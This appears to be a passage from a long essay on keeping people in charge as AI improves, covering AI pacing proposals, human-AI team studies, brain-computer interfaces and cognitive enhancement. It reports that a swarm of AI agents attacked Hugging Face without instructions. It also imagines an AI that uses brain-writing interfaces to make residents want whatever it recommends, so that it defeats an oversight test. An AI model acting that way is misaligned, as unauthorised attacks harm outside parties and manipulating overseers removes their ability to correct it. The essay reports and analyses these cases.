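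All three arrangements would be easier to manage if AI improved more slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, likened political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Two hobbits must rouse him before an army cuts down his forest. A society can try to make its institutions act faster, or it can slow AI development.

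In July 2026, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" proposed slowing AI. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a comment by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, that distinguishes pacing from pausing. Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off. He thinks almost all the signatories want better chatbots, medicine and science but don't want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to arrive in 2027.

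In September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek agreements with countries such as China. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well, and would give the public more time to deliberate.

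Some critics doubt the danger. After Anthropic's earlier warning in June, Scientific American quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who said big AI companies were joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI, and another sceptic who saw no cause for concern. Others suspect that the leading company is inviting rules that suit its business. President Trump has also dismissed fears about AI. The sceptics in June spoke before the Hugging Face attack, which is evidence that some of the danger is real, though it doesn't show how fast AI will improve itself.

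The most common practical objection to slowing American AI is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. So when American companies delay a release, their Chinese rivals also wait longer to learn from it. Limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead more, but according to the article they probably wouldn't eliminate it. These estimates depend on how rivals would respond to a policy nobody has tried, and they would be less reliable if the slowdown lasted for years.

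### Where the slowdown stands

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants a law requiring testing and limiting speed. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, but he proposed no specific levels.

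For now, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Leading models have appeared two to three months apart, so a 90-day wait could last until the next model was ready, but a 14-day wait takes up only a small part of that gap.

The six-week delay is also modest compared with the recent acceleration. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a year brings about 104 weeks of progress at the old speed. Stopping all work for six weeks would still leave 92, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers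 to safety and security work, which may matter more than the delay. Its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected much damage from the delay.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It gives a reason similar to Ashby's, that people might be unable to control a system vastly beyond their understanding, even if it shared their aims perfectly. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable, and that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

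Any such limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a way to coordinate a slowdown, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to the word that came next at step $i$. If it assigns every correct word a one in eight chance, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better. The measure is precise, but it doesn't directly show what a model can do once its developer has trained it further and given it tools. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests.

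Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks these measures fall far short. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he agrees with much of the proposed law but calls Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" and complains that the company is still racing to build superintelligence. In *AI #197*, he adds that rejecting a handover to AI is not a plan, because strong forces would push people towards a handover even if the systems were safe. Lotz reports that some employees within Anthropic have come to expect humanity to hand authority over safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei rejects that view and disputes the report.

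Both companies have chosen to slow down, and either could reverse its decision next month. The public benefits from any care they take but doesn't yet control whether they take it.

### Do the people in charge still make a difference?

Each of these arrangements could leave people participating in name only, so each needs a test. Researchers have mostly asked whether adding a person improves the result. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The teams did better than their best member when people outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

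The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but some later results follow the same pattern. In 2024 Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access often ignored GPT-4 rather than simply approving its answers, and this made their diagnoses less accurate.

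A better division of labour can help. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, an AI system sorted the scans of about 53,000 women by risk. One radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. This arrangement found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual two radiologists for every scan, and reduced the reading work by 44 per cent. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on what the AI could have done without them.

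Accuracy is also only part of the reason to include people. A doctor who makes a diagnosis slightly worse adds nothing to it, but a resident who votes against the recommended budget may just have different priorities for the town. To decide well, both still need enough skill to notice the machine's mistakes, and relying on it may weaken that skill.

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues found signs of this among 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors performed colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI to point out suspicious areas, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, the rate fell to 22.4 per cent.

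The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may have caused the fall. For example, the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors tired or rushed. Still, a similar worry about pilots led the American aviation regulator to urge airlines in 2013 to have them fly by hand more often. Hospitals could schedule some examinations without AI, though patients might object to being examined without it so that doctors can practice.

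How AI advisers behave also affects whether people make their own decisions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 simulated requests for each. Another model marked each answer out of ten, and the table gives the averages as percentages.

| What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respect a user's unusual values | 42.1% |
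| Correct a false claim the user hasn't asked about | 39.6% |
| Leave important life decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Help a student think without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Decline to act as a partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

When users asked a model to make an important decision for them, it typically hesitated but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values, such as a strong preference for palindromes over money. Scores also changed sharply between versions. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent for declining close relationships with users, while Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. Developers can evidently train this behaviour, but the next release can lose it without users having any say.

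Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank the models. Each test is a single exchange, language models wrote the requests, and the human raters often disagreed about what supports a person's agency. An expert who wants a quick answer may find a clarifying question annoying. The newest models in the test are more than a year old, so the scores may not describe current assistants.

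A town could test its own overseers more directly. Airports keep baggage screeners alert by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags and checking whether the screeners spot them. An independent auditor could plant a serious error in one draft budget a year and see whether residents, using their usual AI advisers, found it before the vote. If they did, the auditor could check whether their objection changed the figures.

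## Can brain-computer interfaces let people keep pace?

Some technologists hope that a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both, will let people take in information as fast as an AI system can. That speed would help residents look for an error planted in their town's four-thousand-page budget, for example. People might then direct AI as they direct their own hands, rather than as owners direct a manager.

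### Why merge with machines?

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, in 2016. He thinks people's minds run much faster than their mouths and fingers, and Scientific American reports that he calls this a "bandwidth problem". According to Mint's *Would you get a brain chip implant?*, he wants implants to help people keep pace with superintelligent AI that might go wrong. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, quotes his 2017 prediction that with a close enough connection, the AI would no longer be "other", because "it would be you". Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly sees phones and other external devices as a barrier that slows people's access to AI.

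In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman argued that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so joining them into one team is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he wrote, people may be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. He used "merge" loosely enough to include becoming close friends with a chatbot, and thought the merge had already begun with phones and search engines. His argument works only if the two sides want the same things, which a faster connection doesn't guarantee.

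D. Scott Phoenix, a technology entrepreneur, told the TED conference in 2026 that people would resist brain chips at first, as they did smartphones, then give in once a colleague had one. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with", he said, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). He may be right, but someone who accepts an implant to keep her job would keep up with her colleagues without gaining any say in their shared future.

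### How does an interface read or write to a brain?

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses, which a nearby electrode can detect. Vance's *The Merge*, a magazine profile with the same title as Altman's post, describes how Noland Arbaugh received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Arbaugh is paralysed from the neck down, but neurons in his motor cortex still fire when he tries to move his hand. A program learns which firing patterns go with which intended movements and moves a cursor to match, but this is far from being able to read his opinions.

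Other companies are trying to avoid opening the skull. Synchron puts its device in a blood vessel, where it sits further from the neurons and picks up the blurred activity of many at once. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, plans to combine ultrasound with engineered proteins called molecular reporters. Ultrasound can detect the changes in blood flow that follow brain activity, and the proteins strengthen the signal. Subsense, the company Kurzweil joined, wants people to inhale tiny particles that a magnetic cap would control, and is still experimenting on mice. Conduit, where Bashkansky works, records brain activity from outside the head while people do things such as write, and trains a model to predict text with a similar meaning. The skull blurs these signals, so the model has to rely heavily on what people usually say.

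To read a brain, a device needs a clear enough signal and examples of what the signal means. To write to a brain, it must stimulate the right cells in a pattern the brain can use, which is harder. Stimulation has given users of a robotic arm a sense of touch that helped them control it. Results for sight are much worse. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that after decades of work on implants that stimulate the eye's nerve cells, every patient was still legally blind.

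Writing a skill into the brain would be harder still. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a pianist's skill depends on her own hands, muscles and sense of touch as well as her brain. If a device copied her brain activity into someone with different hands, the activity would still have to fit that person's body and past experience. Jiang thinks stimulation may speed up practice but won't replace it. He leaves open whether a device could write in facts or abstract concepts, such as those taught in a public accounting course, but nobody has shown how to do that either.

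### What can people do with implants now?

Neuralink said it had 21 participants on 28 January 2026. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, updated in late October, still gives that count and says no health regulator has approved the device. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials only for people with quadriplegia or severe speech impairment. Participants have moved cursors and robotic arms, and in July the company released a video of one steering a powered wheelchair. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese report on the company, notes that Neuralink still needs fuller clinical evidence of safety, stability and effectiveness.

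The fastest results come from both academic trials and company claims. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system that lets people type by attempting finger movements. One participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, after a language model tidied the output. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays Neuralink's own typing figure and its target for a new speech trial. The other figures below come from Zheng and Meister.

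| Way of communicating | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Handwriting implant (2021) | 18 |
| Typing implant, faster participant (2026) | 22 |
| Neuralink typing, best reported | 40 |
| Speech implant (2023) | 62 |
| Advanced typist using her hands | 120 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 |
| Recommended pace for a spoken presentation | 160 |

Even the fastest implant in the table is about half as fast as a good typist. The participant who typed 22 words a minute could still speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and so could have dictated much faster.

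Implants do better with cursors, where researchers measure control in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, so ten bits can pick out one option from $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. In 2017 the best of three participants in a Stanford study managed 3.7 bits a second. Neuralink says one of its participants passed 10 in his first week, slightly more than the 8 to 10 that people typically manage with a mouse. The company's implants have so far roughly caught up with the mouse, though after its second operation, in 2024, Musk predicted that they would go on to beat the record by orders of magnitude, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

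None of these trials gave an implant to a healthy person or tested whether it improved anyone's reasoning. The participants still benefited greatly. Arbaugh has gone back to studying neuroscience, and a woman who had been paralysed for twenty years now makes digital art. But these benefits came from regaining the ability to use a computer, which most people already have.

Projects aimed at healthy people are at an earlier stage. Merge Labs announced $252 million of funding in January 2026 and said it was thinking "in decades rather than years", according to Observer. BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an unofficial tracker, lists no published human data. Bashkansky is much more optimistic, imagining useful headbands in 2027 and an AI that feels like a sixth sense by 2035. She compares Conduit's current models to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that wrote fluently but often made no sense. Each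 tenfold increase in hours of recordings brings the Conduit models' predictions closer to what people wrote by the same amount, so matching the improvement from 1,000 to 10,000 hours would take another 90,000 hours. A similarity score also doesn't measure how often the predicted text matches what the person meant.

### Is the channel the bottleneck?

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, think Musk has misidentified the problem. They estimate how many bits a second people use to choose what they do, beginning with a typist who copies out a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives

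$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{second}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{letters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{letter}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}$$

People aren't far faster at taking in information than at acting on it, which suggests that slow hands don't explain this figure. Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in information before they have to move much. In one contest, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, and a record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits a second. Another champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits a second.

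The colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but people use only about one in every hundred million of the bits that reach them. Zheng and Meister don't know why the rest of the brain is so slow. They point out that people seem able to follow only one train of thought at a time, and suggest that this may be left over from early animals, whose brains only had to decide where to swim next.

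If Zheng and Meister are right, a faster connection to a computer would do little for a healthy person. They predict that Musk would communicate with his computer at about 10 bits a second through an implant, and say he could just use a telephone. The same limit applies to reading the town's budget. Its 4,000 pages, at 500 words each, contain about 10 million letters, or 10 million bits at one bit per letter. A home internet connection could deliver them in a tenth of a second. But at 45 bits a second, the fastest reading speed in Zheng and Meister's survey, a resident would need about 62 hours without a break, which is longer than the two days left before the vote.

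For a paralysed person, however, the channel is the bottleneck, so going from 2 bits a second to 10 would let her communicate five times faster. Jiang therefore expects large gains at first, as interfaces bypass damaged nerves, and much smaller ones once the speed of thought becomes the limit.

### How reliable is the 10-bit estimate?

The number is a rough estimate. The rates in Zheng and Meister's own survey range from about 5 bits a second for simple choices to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *The restless brain* cites estimates of 100 or less for conscious awareness. Even at 100 bits a second, the budget would take 28 hours.

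The estimate also leaves out most of what the brain does. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but said the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking. Angle calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing a person's posture ten times a second, using 14 joints each in one of 10 positions, takes about 465 bits a second. This is a good reason to build better artificial limbs, but faster control of movement wouldn't help people manage a budget.

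Angle runs Paradromics, which makes implants, so he has an interest in promoting high-bandwidth interfaces. He is right, though, that a slow mind may need a fast interface. An implant may have to record many neurons to detect one decision, much as a speed camera takes a detailed picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Paradromics reports that its device can carry more than 200 bits a second, but that is the device's capacity, and a faster device doesn't make its user think faster.

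The most serious gap in the evidence is that it all comes from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang allows that the brain might produce plans or ideas faster than the body can express them, and says only experiments can show how much faster. He doubts the difference is orders of magnitude, because brains evolved to control bodies. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet their electrical rhythms kept nearly the same timing. Nobody has reported a healthy volunteer making meaningful choices through an implant at several hundred bits a second, but one such case would prove the sceptics wrong.

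The number of bits in a choice also doesn't measure how much the choice matters. A resident's yes-or-no vote on a budget is a single bit, but it can decide whether her town gets a hospital. People could therefore stay central with a very narrow channel out of the brain, provided they knew which answer to send. Their difficulty is understanding the choice, and an implant that delivered the text of the budget faster wouldn't help with that.

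### What would the brain add?

In June 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts online as roon raised an objection that would apply even if an interface removed the bottleneck: if half of a merged mind is a fast computer and the other half is a slow brain, what does the brain contribute?

This is a problem for Phoenix's argument in particular, because he expects merged people to outcompete everyone else on the grounds that machines make them faster. By the same reasoning, a machine without a brain attached should outcompete a merged person. Her brain would slow the machine down, like the reviewer whose hour takes up most of the cycle, and anyone in a hurry would want to leave it out. Similarly, in experiments, human-AI teams tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human.

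The philosopher Andy Clark would question how the objection divides the mind. In 1998 he and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking. Clark has since applied the idea to AI, arguing that people have always thought with tools as well as brains.

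On this view, the brain and the machine are parts of one thinker, so it makes little sense to ask what the brain adds to the machine. A printed street directory lists more addresses than Otto knows and supplies them faster than he can, but he is the one who wants to see the museum. A person could likewise supply the aims of a merged system while the AI supplied the speed, and she might even learn from the AI. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players, without implants, had begun to make better and more original moves after AI programs surpassed them.

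The reply works well for Otto's notebook, which doesn't make suggestions and isn't updated by a company. An AI system has tendencies that came from its training, and some of them may conflict with what its user wants. Clark and Chalmers's conditions also become a risk when the tool can act. The more readily someone trusts an AI without checking, the stronger the case for counting it as part of her mind, and the less likely she is to notice when it misleads her. People who didn't notice that a photograph had been swapped would be very unlikely to notice if an AI replaced one of their thoughts.

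The extended mind thesis can explain how a person merged with an AI might count as one thinker, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to keep the human part. An employer who pays for results may not care whether the goal came from the human.

### Would the merged person still be you?

The philosopher Susan Schneider worries that people who merge with AI might not survive it. In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, she notes that enthusiasts often think of a person as a pattern of memories, beliefs and ways of thinking, which could continue in a different material. But a radical enhancement changes the pattern, so on that view the person who wakes up afterwards could be someone new. If a person's survival depends instead on their living brain, replacing enough of it with chips would kill them.

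People survive a lot of change. A woman of fifty shares few beliefs or memories with the child she was at five, but most people would still say she is the same person, because each year's changes were small. Merging with AI slowly might preserve a person in the same way. Schneider replies, in effect, that nobody knows how much change is too much, and that a mistake could be fatal without anyone noticing, since the new person would remember being the old one.

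Her worry doesn't apply to today's implants, which add electrodes to a brain and leave nearly all of it in place. But it would matter for the claim that merging keeps humanity central, because if the people who merge don't survive the process, only machines will have kept pace.

### Who decides inside a merged person?

Bashkansky's scenario of a morning in 2027 shows how a user could lose track of her own decisions. She looks at a chart and finds its labels confusing. Her headband's model predicts what she might want to say, writes a request to relabel the chart and automatically sends it to an AI agent. While she makes coffee, she briefly thinks about lunch with a job candidate. The agent infers that she would like an updated chart for the lunch and starts work without being asked.

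She didn't ask for either chart, though she might be pleased with both. Jiang argues that a brain state becomes something a person has said only when that person selects, recognises and authorises it. A brain may prepare several words and use one, or prepare an action and cancel it, and a good decoder could pick up the cancelled action too.

Authorising every message takes time, though. If ten seconds of thought produced one message, she would have 1,440 to check after a four-hour morning. Checking them at five seconds each would take two hours, which would cancel much of the gain in speed. She could leave automatic sending on, as Bashkansky does in the story, and she would still formally be the one giving the orders.

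Interfaces that write to the brain raise a harder problem, because a system could use them to change what people want. The test of the town's influence was what happened when residents wanted something the systems did not recommend. Such a system would always pass, because residents would never want anything it didn't recommend. For example, it could resubmit the old budget and make the residents like it.

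No device can do that, but existing brain stimulators already show how hard it can be to tell which of a person's wishes should count. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man with severe Parkinson's disease whose stimulator let him move but made him manic, so that he ran up large debts. With it switched off, he was calm but bedridden. The doctors had to decide in which state to ask him what he wanted. They asked him with it off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. If an AI replaced the simple stimulator, the AI's manufacturer might decide in which state to ask.

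The manufacturer may also have interests of its own. Altman runs OpenAI and sits on the board of Merge Labs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* says the company is investing because interfaces will give people a natural way to interact with AI. A supplier of both the interface and the model would gain from making one hard to use without the other. It could also change a customer's AI with an update, and new versions can behave very differently. For example, scores for declining close relationships with users fell sharply between versions of Anthropic's models. Someone whose memory and judgement had come to depend on an implant would find it much harder to leave its supplier than a town would find it to cancel a contract for budget software.

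In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an article in *The Nation*, Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's plans for humanity, asks who would own the computers that digital minds ran on. Torres argues that the "tech oligarchs" would never let the masses join them in merging with AI, and adds that people who became pure software, with no bodies and with memories they could share at will, would amount to a new species.

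The prediction about access is doubtful, because companies usually want as many customers as they can get. Merge Labs says its devices should be accessible to anyone, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reports that Musk promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026. Early versions may still be expensive enough to give rich buyers a lead, which can last if it helps them earn more. Torres's question about ownership is harder to answer, and cheap devices would make it more urgent. If a billion people used one company's implant, that company could influence far more decisions than if only billionaires could afford it.

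An implant supplier can harm patients just by going out of business. Zheng and Meister report that the main companies behind artificial retinas have closed, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

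## Can drugs, genetics or brain emulation raise human ability in time?

Students can already take stimulants to think better, couples having fertility treatment can choose between embryos, and some researchers hope to run a human brain on a computer one day. These methods would affect who makes decisions while AI improves only if they raised ability enough, and soon enough. So far the fast methods have weak effects, and the ones that might do much more are slow.

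### What do pills and electric currents do?

Methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamine raise levels of two chemical messengers in the brain, dopamine and noradrenaline, which helps people with attention disorders concentrate. Modafinil keeps people with narcolepsy awake. Some healthy students and office workers take these drugs hoping to work better.

In 2020 Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of methylphenidate, modafinil and amphetamine in healthy adults. Methylphenidate improved test performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no reliable effect. The methylphenidate gain would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. An equal gain on an IQ test, where a standard deviation is 15 points, would be about three points, though the trials mostly tested memory, attention and self-control.

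The drugs may do even less for complicated decisions. In 2023 Bowman and colleagues gave volunteers knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A town faces much the same problem when it chooses projects within a budget. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations than on a placebo, but the sets they chose were worth less. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug.

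Passing a weak electric current through the scalp has had mixed results in studies. In 2015, Horvath, Forte and Carter pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on thinking, although other researchers objected to their pooling method. In 2022, Grover and colleagues reported that four days of a different kind of stimulation improved older adults' recall for at least a month.

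Ordinary schooling probably raises human ability more than drugs, genetics or brain emulation. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. A course in public accounting would be more likely than modafinil to help a resident understand her town's four-thousand-page budget, though the drug might keep her awake while she reads it.

### How much could parents gain by choosing an embryo?

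In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. As *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* describes, a clinic can remove a few cells from each one five to seven days after fertilisation and test their DNA. A company can then add up the small effects of thousands of DNA variants to get a polygenic score, which predicts a trait that many genes influence. If parents choose the embryo with the highest score for IQ instead of one at random, the expected gain is

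$$\text{gain} = \sigma \times E_n$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos, and $E_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ random draws from a standard bell curve. $E_n$ is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) took the standard deviation, $\sigma$, to be 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos would then gain $7.5 \times 1.54 \approx 11.5$ points. The best of a hundred would gain about 19, which is less than twice as much from ten times as many embryos.

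Their figure requires a very good score. Only about half of the genetic variation in a population appears among embryos with the same parents. If a score explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in IQ across the population, then roughly

$$\sigma = 15\sqrt{R^2/2}$$

which is 7.5 when $R^2$ is one half. Weaker scores give much smaller gains:

| Share of IQ variation the score explains | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
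|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 33% | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

The third row is close to an estimate in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most nine points, using the common DNA variants that researchers usually measure.

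Existing scores belong nearer the top of the table. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. They also found that in large families the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest. Shai Carmi, one of the researchers, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that current scores explained about 5 to 10 per cent of differences in cognitive ability, and that parents could expect a gain of three or four points.

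Some companies promise more. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that Heliospect Genomics had told prospective customers that choosing the best of ten embryos would add more than six IQ points. By the formula, that would require a score that explains at least 13 per cent of the variation. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics began selling a service for about $6,000 that compares embryos on traits including IQ. The resulting children are too young for anyone to check the predictions against their adult abilities.

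Polygenic scores also tend to work less well within families than in the general population, as *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) notes in a study of breast cancer risk. With IQ, one likely reason is that parents who pass on favourable variants often also provide more books and better schools. Siblings generally share those advantages, so the part of a score that reflects them doesn't help tell siblings apart. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) reports warnings from professional societies that polygenic embryo screening isn't ready for clinical use.

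Even with a perfect genetic score, embryo selection would take decades to have an effect. A child from an embryo chosen in early 2027 will turn 20 in late 2047. If AI companies keep releasing leading models every two or three months, they will have released between 80 and 120 more by then. Selection would also affect few children, since IVF accounts for only about 2.5 per cent of American births. If it raised every one of those children by three points, their generation's average would rise by less than a tenth of a point.

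A small rise in a group's average IQ greatly increases the share of people with very high scores. If the average rises by three points, the share above 145 nearly doubles, from about 0.13 to 0.26 per cent. A rise of 11.5 points would multiply that share by about nine. Having more such people could speed up science if a few exceptional researchers make many of the important discoveries. Even so, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the following 50 years.

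Repeating the selection would do much more. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them and select again, so a generation might take months instead of decades. Shulman and Bostrom thought five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add less than 65 points. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown in the laboratory, but doing this safely in humans is much harder. A score based on today's population might also fail for children with gene combinations nobody has ever had. The last generation would still need 20 years to grow up.

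Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. Each variant has only a small effect on intelligence, so a large gain would take many accurate edits. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of ten points would take 50 edits, and any of them could damage DNA elsewhere. Editing adults would probably achieve less, because much of the variation in ability comes from genes that act while the brain is developing, as Shulman noted in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023).

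### What would it take to run a brain on a computer?

Whole brain emulation would produce a person made of software, whom others could copy and perhaps speed up, but it wouldn't raise anyone's ability at first. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) counts a model as an emulation only if it behaves like a brain because it reproduces the brain's internal processes at some chosen level of detail, so a language model trained on someone's diary doesn't qualify. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or say that it didn't.

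Emulating a brain takes three steps. Researchers first scan the brain by preserving it chemically, cutting it into very thin slices and photographing them in enough detail to show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons. Software then reconstructs the brain by tracing each neuron through the images, and people correct the mistakes. Finally, researchers simulate the brain by writing equations for the neurons and tuning them to match recordings from living brains. The scan destroys the brain, so with current methods a person would have to die before being emulated.

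| Brain | Neurons | Wiring map | What models have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete since 1986 | Crawl, without learning |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Reproduce parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Largest dense map covers 0.2% of the brain | Reproduce small regions |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Run every neuron, with mostly guessed wiring |

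Brain mapping has progressed quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far.

But a map doesn't show how a brain behaves. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have emulated a whole fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, and connected it to a virtual body, as The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Two weeks later, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team made a virtual fly walk using the wiring of a worm, after training an extra network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. Eon had also used training to join the pieces of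 its model. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, other scientists think even random wiring might work, so a walking fly is little evidence that the brain inside it is accurate. Eon's head of engineering, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, agreed that the company's model was not a full copy of a fly.

People have since made virtual flies play video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) looked at how these demonstrations worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map records how many connections run between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell.

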